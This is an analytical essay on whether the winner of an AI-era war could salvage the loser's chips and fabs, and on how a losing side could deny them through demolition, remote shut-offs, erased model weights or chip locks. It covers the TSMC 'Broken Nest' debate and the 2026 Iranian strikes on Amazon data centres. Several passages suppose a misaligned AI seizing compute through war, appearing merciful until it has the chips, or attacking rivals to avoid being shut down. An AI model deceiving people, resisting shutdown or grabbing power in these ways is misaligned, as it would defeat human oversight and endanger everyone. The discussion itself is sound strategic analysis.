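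Missiles that hit a server hall destroy the chips the winner would want. An attacker that planned to salvage them could instead hit the power lines and cooling equipment, which would stop the chips without breaking them, and make repairs after the war. But in a close fight, it might have to strike the server halls anyway. A side that wins narrowly therefore needs to salvage the largest share of the loser's hardware but is also the most likely to have destroyed it. If the loser surrenders early, however, nearly all the hardware could remain intact.

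### Why captured chips lose value

Even undamaged chips soon make up a smaller share of the world's compute, because factories keep producing more and better ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5 times a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant.

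If sales keep doubling at this pace, the total stock will too, and about half of the world's AI computing power will always be less than nine months old. If the winner captured chips that made up 40 percent of the world's compute, those chips would make up 20 percent after nine months and 2.5 percent after three years.

The same growth rate gives a rough way to measure what salvage is worth. Let W be the compute the winner has left after the war, L the loser's compute before it, and s the salvage fraction. If the winner's own stock would otherwise double every nine months, salvage saves it

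t = 9 × log₂(1 + sL/W)

months of growth. A winner that doubles its compute through salvage gains nine months. That could be decisive during an intelligence explosion, when Kokotajlo and Davidson think even a six-month lead could be enormous, but it would matter much less if AI progress were slow.

The gain also depends heavily on which side wins. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If China captured all of the American share intact and kept its own, it would have about eight times as much compute as before, equivalent to 27 months of growth. If the United States captured all of China's, it would gain less than two months. A misaligned AI that started on a few stolen servers could gain more than either. Capturing the loser's hardware is therefore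 most dangerous when the weaker side wins, which is easier to imagine in a cyberwar than in a war decided by numbers.

Each captured chip also falls behind newer models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a new chip is about four times as powerful as one made three years earlier. The gap may be wider for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold.

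Kshirsagar estimates that a chip stays competitive at the frontier for only one or two years, although companies often spread its cost over five or six in their accounts. The hourly rent for an H100, the Nvidia chip behind much of the 2023 AI boom, had fallen from a peak of more than $8 to about $2.10 by December 2025. The Blackwell chips that followed are roughly 25 times as efficient. When electricity is scarce, a data centre's owner eventually does better to discard working chips and use the power for new ones. For a conqueror that can get new chips, the building and its power supply may stay valuable longer than the chips inside.

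These are peacetime prices, though, and a winner preparing for another war would care less about whether an old chip earned enough to cover its electricity. If it had power to spare, it could run the old chips alongside the new. More importantly, captured chips lose relative value only while someone is making new ones. If the war had destroyed the fabs or cut off their supplies, the surviving chips would keep their share of the world's compute until they wore out, and the winner might control most of it for years.

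### Are fabs the larger prize?

As long as fabs can keep working, they are worth more than the chips already in use. The world's stock of computing power is doubling every nine months, so in that time the fabs produce as much as existed at the start. If their output stopped growing on the day they were captured, they would still produce that much in about 13 months. A winner that took every fab but none of the existing chips could therefore have as much computing power as all its rivals combined after about a year, provided the rivals could get no new chips elsewhere.

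Keeping a fab working is the hard part, because it needs engineers who know the process and a constant supply of chemicals, gases, silicon wafers and spare parts, many of them from abroad. *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (Brooks, 1999) describes the same problem for industry in general. A conqueror that took a country with a car industry could once expect to find nearly everything it needed to build cars. Now the engine may come from one country, the body panels from another and the transmission from a third. A captured transmission factory still has some value, but its new owner has to build plants for the missing parts, convert existing ones or buy the parts abroad.

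Buying abroad may be difficult after a war of conquest. Brooks expected that foreign companies would gradually stop dealing with a captured factory, because fighting could damage it, sanctions could cut it off, and the conqueror might confiscate their property. They would also stop improving it, so its technology would soon become outdated. Production was most dispersed in industries with heavy research and high fixed costs, including electronic components and computers. Those industries would also add most to a conqueror's military power.

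The same is true of chipmaking today. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain. The same fab could therefore be worth more to one conqueror than to another. A winner that also captured the countries supplying the machines and materials would avoid the problem, but it would have to conquer much of the industrial world to do so. Otherwise it would have to trade with bystanders or learn to make what they supplied. Until it could make those things itself, the bystanders could limit its growth by refusing to sell, even if they were too weak to fight it.

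### Does conquest pay?

Political scientists made a version of this argument long before AI. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera calls a resource cumulative if whoever controls it can readily use it to seize more. Compute would be highly cumulative if the salvage argument were right. But Van Evera thinks such resources are rare in the modern world, and that even successful aggression brings few benefits.

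Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) concludes that conquest can be profitable if the conqueror is ruthless enough, and that a richer, more developed country can be easier to exploit. The usual view was that modern nationalism makes any occupation unprofitable, because of strikes, sabotage and uprisings. Liberman studied five occupations of industrial societies, including the German occupation of Western Europe in the Second World War and the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe. His measure resembles the salvage fraction. Captured resources are 50 percent cumulative if the conqueror can mobilise them at half the rate at which it mobilises its own. Liberman considered it a conservative estimate that a conquered country is half as valuable, economically, as a committed ally.

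*How Occupied France Financed its own Exploitation in World War II*, by the economists Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, puts French payments to Germany at nearly 20 percent of GDP in the incomplete first year of the occupation and well over a third in 1941 and 1942. Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that they reached 55.5 percent of French output in 1943. Official GDP missed a large black market, which inflates these percentages, but they also leave out goods the Germans seized without compensation. France had fallen quickly in 1940, and its government handed over more than the armistice required.

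That makes France a favourable case for the conqueror. Brooks argues that Liberman's examples are biased because countries that are easy to defeat are often easy to exploit, for the same reasons. Britain might have been far less profitable to occupy. Brooks also disputes the Soviet case, the only one from after the Second World War. The Soviet prime minister was shocked to learn in 1988 that subsidies to the Eastern European allies were an estimated $17 billion a year. Liberman left out the cost of the fighting and of any sanctions by other states, and accepted that conquest usually doesn't pay once these are included. His 50 percent can't be compared directly with the 50 percent tipping point in the battle example, because it leaves out what the war destroyed.

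Much of the remaining disagreement is about workers. Brooks gives several reasons why an economy based on knowledge should be worth less to a conqueror than one based on land or heavy industry. Its most skilled people may flee, and many machines are much less useful without the workers trained to operate them. A conqueror also can't easily tell whether a researcher is thinking or avoiding work, and close supervision tends to reduce innovation. Investors who expect the conqueror to confiscate their money will not fund new ideas.

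Something similar has happened in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. *Russia's Costly Conquest in Ukraine* cites studies estimating that nearly 90 percent of the population of some regions has fled since 2014. Most of those who remained would not collaborate, so Moscow had to bring in Russians to fill important management posts.

A winning AI could supply its own managers and researchers by loading thousands of copies of itself into captured data centres. If the copies all wanted the same thing, none would flee, strike or need watching. They could learn to run unfamiliar machines from manuals, records and perhaps the loser's own models. An AI that ran the economy directly would also not need private investors' trust. Most of Brooks's reasons for thinking knowledge is hard to conquer would then no longer apply.

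The winner would still need people for physical work until robots can replace failed parts, maintain power stations and repair the machines in a fab. Liberman's evidence suggests that the winner could force many people to do this work. Van Evera had argued that a conqueror would have to ban the computers and photocopiers that a modern economy needs, because they also spread subversive ideas. Liberman replied that the same technology helps the police watch people. AI would make surveillance much cheaper, so a ruthless winner might get more out of an unwilling population than any past occupier did.

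Automation does not solve the problem of dispersed production, because even a perfectly obedient workforce can't make chips without materials and equipment that someone else still controls. Brooks's argument about supply chains therefore applies to an AI war much better than the arguments about flight and resistance do, at least while the winner needs something it has not captured and cannot make.

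Overestimating how much hardware can be salvaged could itself be dangerous. Van Evera found that governments often overestimate how cumulative resources are, and argued that this mistake helps cause wars. States compete more fiercely for resources when they expect each gain or loss to lead to more. A government that believed it could double its strength by capturing an enemy's data centres would have a reason to strike first, even if most of the captured chips would not work for it.

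## Could the losing side keep its hardware out of the winner's hands?

A side that can no longer save its data centres may still be able to wreck them, lock them or erase what is on them. In the earlier example, where the winner has 60 units left and a bystander has 70, the loser would have to deny the winner more than seven eighths of the loser's 80 units to keep the winner weaker than the bystander. If the loser denied the winner only a little over half, the winner would overtake the bystander but still end the war weaker than it began.

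The methods differ in who has to act and how much the winner can recover. The times below are rough estimates that assume someone prepared before the war.

| Method | Who must act | Time needed | What the winner could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demolition | People or machines at each site | Minutes to hours | Buildings, grid connections, anything the demolition missed |
| Remote disabling | Whoever controls the shut-off command | Minutes, if the network still works | Undamaged machines that it might restart |
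| Erasing keys and model weights | The operator or its software | Seconds for a key, longer for every copy | All the hardware |
| Locks that need regular permission | Nobody, if permission expires by itself | Until the last permission runs out | All the hardware, if it breaks the lock |
| Withholding parts and repairs | Foreign suppliers | Weeks to years | Use of the machines until they fail |

### Wrecking the hardware

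One chip is easy to break, but a large data centre holds tens of thousands or more, and the staff may have little warning. A government that wanted to be sure of destroying the hardware would have to prepare each site for demolition in peacetime, at the risk of accidents and probably against the wishes of the companies that own the buildings.

Thorough demolition can leave an invader with almost nothing. In August 1942 Germany, which was short of oil, captured the Soviet oilfield at Maikop. The field had produced tens of thousands of barrels a day, but Soviet crews had already wrecked the wells and equipment. Daniel Yergin writes in *The Prize*, a history of the oil industry, that by January 1943 the Germans were getting no more than 70 barrels a day, which is a salvage fraction of well under 1 percent.

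The defenders at Maikop had advantages that the loser of an AI war might lack. The front had been approaching for weeks, so the crews had time to work. The Germans also left after less than six months, and they would have recovered more oil if they had stayed longer, because it was still in the ground. A burned chip can't be recovered, so in that respect demolition should work better on a data centre than on an oilfield.

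In 1941 the Soviet Union also moved more than 1,500 factories east, out of German reach. Evacuation is better than demolition because the retreating side keeps its machines, but the Soviet evacuation took months and needed a vast territory to retreat into. In a cyberwar there might be no time to evacuate, because the winner might control a data centre before anyone on site noticed an attack.

### Erasing the models

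Model weights are much easier to destroy than chips. If an operator stores the weights encrypted, erasing the key, a short string of digits, makes the whole file unreadable. Software could erase the key automatically when it detected a break-in. The operator would also have to deal with backups and with the unencrypted copy in the memory of the chips running the model, although cutting the power normally clears that memory.

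The losing side can leave a copy of its model with an ally or on a hidden drive, and load it again if it ever gets its hardware back. But the winner still captures every chip in working order and can run its own model on them.

Erasing weights matters most when the side with the better AI loses, perhaps because its enemy had more drones. If that enemy captured the weights as well as the chips, it would gain a better AI and the machines to run it on. A winner that already had the better model would gain much less from the loser's weights. Erasure does nothing about copies that spies or hackers took earlier, which the owner may not know about.

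### A plan to break Taiwan's fabs

The best-known proposal for denying salvage to the winner concerns Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. McKinney and Harris (2021) argued in *Broken Nest* that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded.

McKinney and Harris believed that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. Threatening to defeat an invasion would then not deter China, so they looked for a way to make a successful invasion unattractive. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, and losing TSMC would halt much of its high-tech industry during a war. They also proposed evacuating the engineers who run the fabs, and suggested that Taiwan could aim missiles at chip factories on the mainland.

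Taiwan might have very little time to carry out the threat. A Chinese analyst told McKinney and Harris that China's armed forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours, while the United States and Japan would need 24 to respond. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs once an invasion was confirmed, partly to convince China that Taiwan would go through with it.

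McKinney and Harris found a precedent in Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck the iron mines that supplied German industry. Germany never invaded, but it is hard to know how much the threat contributed, because Germany also had less to gain from invading while Sweden was selling it the ore. McKinney and Harris likewise wanted to pair their threat with reassurance, including a US promise not to support Taiwanese independence.

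The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* objects that China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry, and would want it just as much if it were poor and agrarian. It also argues that talk of destroying the fabs helps Chinese propaganda portray the United States as an untrustworthy partner, and may make the Taiwanese less willing to resist. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's forces would need advanced chips for their missiles during the war.

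Eric Chan of the US Air Force thought the threatened damage too small to matter. Cliff (2022) agreed on this point in *Broken Nest*, a podcast about the article. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5 percent of its economy, and a war would probably end that trade whatever happened to the fabs. Cliff still thought the proposal had some value, because anything that makes an invasion more costly helps deter it.

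According to the Council on Foreign Relations, demolition is also unnecessary. The fabs depend on American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for equipment and support, and the United States could forbid those companies to help. This policy would exploit the problem of dispersed production that Brooks described, and the people who must carry it out are far from the fighting.

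McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replies that this amounts to an invitation to take the fabs. Chinese engineers had already done better with older chipmaking machines than many expected, and given time they would probably get captured fabs working well enough. An AI that had just won a war might need less time. Withholding parts would therefore probably only slow the winner down.

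### Turning machines off from a distance

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in a story that TechCentral republished, that TSMC and the Dutch company ASML could disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. Only ASML makes these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest transistors. Each is about the size of a bus and costs more than €200 million. ASML can shut them down remotely through the access it uses to service and update them. It had assured the Dutch government that it could do this, and the government had simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

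The story relies on anonymous sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry all declined to comment. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had hinted at something similar in an earlier CNN interview, saying that "nobody can control TSMC by force". No one outside the companies knows how long skilled engineers with full access to a disabled machine would need to get it working again. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines need so much upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, so a captor that overcame the shut-off would still run short of parts. Meanwhile, it would have the buildings, the older machines and any finished chips.

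McKinney sees several advantages in using a signal instead of demolition. A signal can reach every machine at nearly the same time, and accidents are less likely. The involvement of ASML and the Dutch government also makes the threat to disable the machines more credible, because an invader can threaten officials in Taipei much more easily than officials in The Hague.

But the shut-off signal has to get through. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and McKinney warns that China could cut them before invading and jam the remaining links. Satellite links would help, but OneWeb, the service Taiwan was acquiring in 2024, is easier to jam than Starlink because its satellites do not pass signals to one another. In an AI war the communications network would be among the first targets, so a shut-off that depends on it may fail when the losing side needs it.

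One remedy is to reverse the signal, so that a machine stops working when the signal from its owner stops. Cutting the cables would then disable the machines instead of saving them. But an ordinary network failure could also disable them, as could an enemy that wanted to stop production without invading.

### Location checks and locks in chips

The United States is considering a related measure to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to verify where advanced chips are. Exporters might use inspections, statements by the companies involved, or signals from the chips.

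The signal method estimates how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server sends the message, and the chip answers with a code that no other device can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated this kind of check on Nvidia's H100 chips.

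In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites a different account from Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could track the chips, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

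By November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defence bill's text, released on 8 December, would further restrict China's access to AI chips. Even if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, it may take effect slowly, because the version that a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also criticises it for allowing periodic inspections, because a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

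None of this would do much against a conqueror. A location check detects chips that have been moved, but the chips in a captured data centre would stay where they are and keep passing the test. The act would not make them stop working either. The Center for AI Safety's page supporting the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, stresses that it does not require a kill switch, or a geofence that would disable a chip outside an approved area. The location data might still help a third party that wanted to bomb captured data centres, by showing which ones held the most chips.

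To stop the winner from using captured chips, a lock would have to depend on who is using them. For example, each chip could need a new digitally signed permission every two weeks. If the loser stopped issuing permissions just before its defeat, the captured chips would shut down within two weeks. To keep them running, the winner would have to seize the signing key, force someone to use it, or alter the chips.

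A determined captor might break the locks on captured chips. Film and games companies have spent decades building locks to resist customers who physically have the product, and hackers have broken many of them. The winner of an AI war would have the chips, plenty of time and an AI that was probably very good at finding flaws. But even a lock that eventually broke could be useful, because the captured chips' share of the world's compute would halve every nine months as long as the fabs kept running.

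Nvidia opposes any such lock and has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company has commercial reasons, since foreign customers may not want chips that an American official can turn off. In an AI war, security would be an even stronger reason to oppose the locks. An attacker that gained control of them could shut down its enemy's compute, win the war and then turn everything back on, capturing intact the hardware that the locks were meant to deny it.

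### Would the loser go through with it?

A working shut-off helps only if the losing side is willing to use it. Intact hardware is one of the few things a defeated side can still trade, so a government facing defeat might well hand over its data centres in return for its people's safety. In 1940 France came closer to such a bargain than to a scorched-earth policy, and it went on to supply Germany with enormous resources.

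Such a bargain depends on the winner keeping its word after it no longer needs to. A loser that expects the winner to kill or enslave its people either way has little reason to leave its hardware intact. A winner with a reputation for mercy will therefore tend to capture more hardware than a brutal one, and a clever misaligned AI would have good reason to seem merciful until it had the chips.

If the loser is a misaligned AI, people can't count on it to keep its hardware from the winner. Destroying the hardware might mean destroying itself, though this would matter less to an AI that had copies elsewhere or cared only about its goals, not its survival. And if people were likely to recover from the war and delete both AIs, the loser might do better by giving its chips to the winner in return for a share in what the winner later achieved.

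An obedient AI would let its government decide whether to destroy the hardware. The government might still choose not to, because the survivors would need the hardware too, whether to run hospitals and power grids or to resist the winner later. In 2023 Michèle Flournoy, a former senior US defence official, rejected destroying TSMC and estimated that it would do $2 trillion of damage to the world economy in the first year. McKinney answers that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway, and asks whether Flournoy would want to keep buying chips from occupied Taiwan.

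A reversible lock avoids some of this loss, because survivors who kept the key could bring the machines back. But it also gives the winner a reason to hunt for the key or torture whoever has it. McKinney prefers threatening damage that nobody can undo, since an invader that hopes to reverse it has less to fear.

Much of the benefit of denial goes to bystanders, who would otherwise face a stronger winner, while the loser bears the damage. This is an argument for letting someone other than the loser decide when to destroy the hardware. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan* reports that Elbridge Colby, then the nominee for a senior post at the US Department of Defense, did not want to leave the fabs' destruction to Taiwan's government or military. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends building data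 centres far from cities, which would let outsiders bomb them with fewer deaths. The recommendation was meant to let rivals sabotage a dangerous AI project before it gave one state dominance, rather than to keep hardware from the winner of a war.

But outsiders may act too soon or misjudge the loser. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, compared destroying TSMC to Britain's attack on the French fleet in July 1940, after France had surrendered to Germany. Britain feared that Germany would take the ships, and its attack killed nearly 1,300 sailors who had been British allies weeks before. French naval leaders had promised that Germany would never get the fleet. When German troops tried to seize the ships at Toulon in 1942, the French crews sank their own ships.

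### What can go wrong with an automatic trigger

An automatic trigger takes the decision away from people who might be frightened or bribed, but it would have to work at nearly every site. Suppose the loser in the running example has its 80 units in 20 equal data centres, and the demolition system at each site works 90 percent of the time. If three systems fail, the winner gains 12 units and goes from 60 to 72, which is more than the bystander's 70. If failures are independent, the chance of three or more is about 32 percent. An attacker that found a flaw common to all the systems could prevent the demolition of every data centre.

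A more sensitive trigger would fail less often but go off by mistake more often. A 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year adds up to nearly 10 percent over a decade. A false alarm would destroy the country's whole AI industry in peacetime. An enemy might also fake the signs of an invasion to make its rival destroy its own hardware. Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder to attack but would also prevent it from deterring anyone.

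### Can the threat prevent the war?

Denial would be most valuable if the threat of it prevented an attack, since an attacker that expects to find only wreckage has less reason to attack. Suppose a state gives itself a 60 percent chance of winning and expects to lose 40 units of value from the war. It values the enemy's territory at 50 units and the fabs, in working order, at another 40. Its expected gain from attacking is 0.6 × 90 = 54, which exceeds its expected losses, so it attacks. If it is certain that the defender would destroy the fabs, the expected gain falls to 0.6 × 50 = 30, which is less than its expected losses, so it does not attack.

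The threat to destroy the fabs can work even if the attacker isn't certain they would be destroyed. With these numbers, it won't attack as long as it thinks the chance of destruction is above about 58 percent. But if it values the territory alone at 100, an attack is worth 60 even without the fabs, and no threat to destroy them will deter it.

The dispute about Taiwan is largely over which of these cases describes China. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks China's leaders would accept almost any economic cost. Cliff adds that unification matters to them mainly as a symbol and as a condition of staying in power, so outsiders can't calculate how much they would sacrifice for it. McKinney points out that China has wanted Taiwan for 75 years without invading, which suggests that costs do matter. Some influential Chinese writers have also treated the fabs as worth capturing. In 2022, for example,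 the economist Chen Wenling called for China to seize TSMC to secure its industry.

McKinney also notes that if export controls push China to make its own chips, China will lose less when TSMC's factories are destroyed, which weakens the threat to destroy them. If China tries to make its own chips and fails, capturing the factories may look like the only way to keep up in computing. The same could apply to any AI developer whose rivals had cut it off from new chips.

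A threat to destroy one's own chips might deter a misaligned AI more easily than it would deter China, because the AI would have no national grievances and might mostly want compute from a war. An AI that started with a few stolen servers would gain little from defeating a rival whose chips had all been destroyed. But it might instead attack because it expected its rivals to shut it down, or because they stood in the way of something else it wanted. If it mainly wanted its rivals gone, a rival that destroyed its own data centres would be helping it.

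## How long could destruction delay the winner, and would the time help?

If the threat of destruction fails to prevent a war, the destruction itself may still slow the winner down. The evidence on how long the delay would last comes mainly from a computer model and a recent war. The model, published in 2026, estimates how long attacks on American or Chinese compute would postpone superintelligent AI. In the war, Iran hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and six months later Amazon still could not restore all of them. Neither case involves the winner of an AI war, who might recover more slowly than either suggests or might have little need to recover.

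### How the model measures delay

The model was built to examine whether states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. It calculates when a country would have enough compute to train an AI of a given ability, with and without an attack on its AI programme. The delay is the difference between the two dates. The targets include an AI that is better than people at AI research and a superintelligence.

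The targets are measured in effective compute, which depends on both hardware and software. If a new algorithm lets developers train an equally good model with half the calculations, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. A country can reach the target by adding chips or by improving its algorithms. Bombing its chips slows both, because researchers need compute to test new ideas, but it can't undo the improvements they have already made.

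The estimate of how fast the world's compute will grow comes from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean. Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters show each country's share of that compute and how much of each share is in the country's largest sites. The data on China are thin, so its share is based on other estimates, which put it at about 14 percent. That share is lowered to 9 percent by the date of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly stopped legal chip exports, smuggling and the remote use of chips abroad. The estimate of software progress uses a model by the AI Futures Project, in which more compute leads to better algorithms.

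The author then varied the share of a country's compute that an attack destroys, whether the attack also hits chip production, whether it happens once or continues, and whether the government pools the surviving compute. These were the results without pooling.

| Attack | Delay |
|---|---|
| Destroying 50–90% of present compute, once | Very little |
| Hitting chip production, once | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but mainly if it happens early |
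| Both, once | A similar peak, but later attacks still work fairly well |
| Both, then destroying 90% of new compute every month | The longest |
| Any of these in the last year before superintelligence | Three years at most |

The author's rule of thumb is that attacks on compute delay the winner by roughly one to five years. The three-year limit applies only to attacks in the final year, so delays of four or five years presumably require an earlier attack. The weakest attacks cause delays of less than a year. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper on alternatives to an AI race, similarly concludes, without a model, that sabotage might hold back the most advanced systems for a while but would not plausibly halt AI progress permanently.

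### Why destroyed chips matter so little

A country could lose 90 percent of its compute and hardly fall behind, because most of the compute it will have in a few years does not exist yet and so cannot be bombed.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its total doubles every nine months, roughly the recent global pace. An attack destroys 90 units, but the fabs keep delivering new chips on the original schedule.

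| Months after the attack | Compute without an attack | Compute after the attack | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 30 months |
| 9 | 200 | 110 | 8 months |
| 18 | 400 | 310 | 3 months |
| 36 | 1,600 | 1,510 | Less than 1 month |

The country never gets the 90 units back, but after three years they are less than 6 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. It passes its old total after about eight months. If compute doubled every 18 months instead, this would take about 17 months, so destruction delays the country longer when the industry is growing slowly.

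Research also slows by a smaller proportion than the compute lost, because each extra chip adds less to progress than the one before. If research speed rose with the square root of compute, for example, destroying half of the compute would leave research at 71 percent of its old speed, destroying 90 percent would leave it at 32 percent, and destroying 99 percent would leave it at 10 percent. This is why the author found that the last few percent of a country's compute matter most, and why an attack that misses them achieves much less than it appears to.

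### Stopping new chips instead

Attacks on chip production cause longer delays because they stop the growth that would otherwise make up for the damage. If production stops for two years and then resumes at its old level, the country stays two years behind in hardware, no matter how long production grows afterward. The model's author estimates that destroying the most advanced fabs and the plants that package their chips would probably remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years.

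How much an attack on the fabs delays a country depends heavily on timing. If compute doubles every nine months, 94 percent of the compute a country needs has yet to be made three years before it reaches its target. Three months before, only 21 percent is left to make, so attacking the fabs would not stop much. Also attacking existing data centres helps, because a country that has lost its old chips depends more on new ones.

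The method works best years before AI becomes dangerous, when governments have the least evidence that they need it. In an AI war it would probably be used late, because AI that can fight such a war is likely to appear when much of the hardware is already in place. The three-year limit is therefore probably a better guide to the aftermath than the five years at the top of the author's range. A war fought with much weaker AI, such as simple drones, could come earlier.

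Continuing attacks avoid the problem of timing. In the model, the attacker first hits the fabs and destroys 90 percent of the country's compute, then destroys 90 percent of whatever the country adds each month. Even without the damage to the fabs, this would hold the country in the example to a tenth of its planned compute and keep it 30 months behind. But the attacker has to be able to find and reach new data centres for years.

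### How pooling can cancel an attack

A government can also make better use of the compute it still has. Normally several companies share a country's chips and use many of them to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take most of the surviving chips and give them to its best AI developer. In the model, that developer gets 90 percent of the surviving chips and 90 percent of those built later, and uses them all for research.

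Suppose the leading company has a quarter of its country's compute. In the model, such a company initially uses 37 percent of its compute for customers, which would leave about 16 percent of the national total for research. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of the country's compute, the company would get nine-tenths of what remained, or 9 percent of the original total. Its research compute would fall by a little under half rather than by 90 percent. If the attack destroyed only half of the country's compute, the company would get 45 percent of the original total, almost three times its research compute before the attack.

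The author found that pooling compute nearly cancels the effect of a single attack on both data centres and chip production. If the attack hits only chip production, the leading company can end up with more compute than in peacetime, which speeds up the programme the attack was meant to stop. For example, a blockade of Taiwan might frighten the US government into pooling compute that it would otherwise have left with many companies.

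This is a strong result, but it depends on the country having a lot of compute that it was not using for AI research, and on a government being able to hand thousands of scattered chips to one company and put them to work quickly. Chips in different cities are harder to combine for training one large model than chips in the same building, though they can still run many smaller experiments.

### What changes after a war

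A country that has just fought an AI war would probably have pooled its compute, so it would have no civilian chips left to take over and could not use them to offset further losses. In the model, the country keeps to its original building schedule, which would be harder after a war. The author acknowledges that attacks would scare off private investors and insurers, but assumes that the government would pay instead. A government that had just won a ruinous war might be unable to, and its foreign suppliers might refuse to deal with it.

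The winner may also have advantages that the model leaves out. It can add the loser's surviving hardware to its own, as the salvage argument assumes. More importantly, it already has the AI that won the war. The model measures the time until a country can train a certain AI, but if that AI exists before the attack, the winner will still know how to build it after its data centres are bombed. As long as one copy of the weights survives, a winner with a tenth of its compute left could run about a tenth as many copies, each as capable as before.

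In that case, destruction delays the growth of the winner's numbers and industry. This may still be important, because a winner with few chips and no factories can't watch every country or build large numbers of weapons, even if its AI is better than everyone else's. But the model's one to five years do not measure how long it would take to rebuild factories, power stations and armies. Rebuilding them could take much longer than replacing chips in peacetime, or much less time if the AI could design good robots and build them quickly.

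The model's strongest attack also requires an attacker that can still fight. The losing side might manage one last strike on the winner's data centres, but it could not keep destroying new ones every month after its defeat. Only a third party or an undefeated part of the losing side could do that. If the winner is weak enough to defeat, such an attacker might do better to use its weapons for that than to slow the winner's research.

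The model covers only attacks on compute. Cyberattacks that ruin training runs, electricity shortages, and the deaths or flight of researchers could also lengthen the delay. These problems would hurt a state more than an AI that does its own research, but both need electricity. The forecasts of compute and software progress are also uncertain, and an error in the growth rate would affect every scenario. No one has tested the model against a real war on AI infrastructure, because none has happened on that scale.

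### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The nearest real case is much smaller. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran a few days earlier. Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that drones directly struck two of the centres, in the United Arab Emirates, and that another landed near the third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power, and in some cases the water used to fight fires did further damage.

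Cloud companies guard against accidents by dividing each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one zone. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones at once and impaired one in Bahrain, so backup plans that relied on a neighbouring zone failed. Customers with copies of their data in another part of the world could still recover.

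Two days after the strikes, Amazon said recovery in the UAE was progressing. But drones hit Bahrain again a few weeks later, and the last strike reported that spring, in early April, left several zones completely down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, Amazon then expected restoring normal operations in the UAE to take several months. Shock waves and fires had damaged equipment that the drones did not hit directly, and cooling systems had failed.

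The reports from July are harder to judge. After a truce broke down, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said on 21 July that it had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation the next day. Amazon's status page listed the Bahrain region as unavailable, but that proved little because the region had been offline for months. Three days later, the Guard said it had destroyed the "remaining" building, according to RIA Novosti's *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim to have destroyed the whole facility.

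*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN story published by Egypt Independent, reports that satellite images showed extensive damage at the Bahrain site. It treats the July missile attack as having happened, and counts at least five data centres in the region, including one in Iran, that Iran or the United States had attacked by early August. Amazon declined to comment. Earlier strikes had also hit the Bahrain site, so the images do not establish that the July missiles destroyed it.

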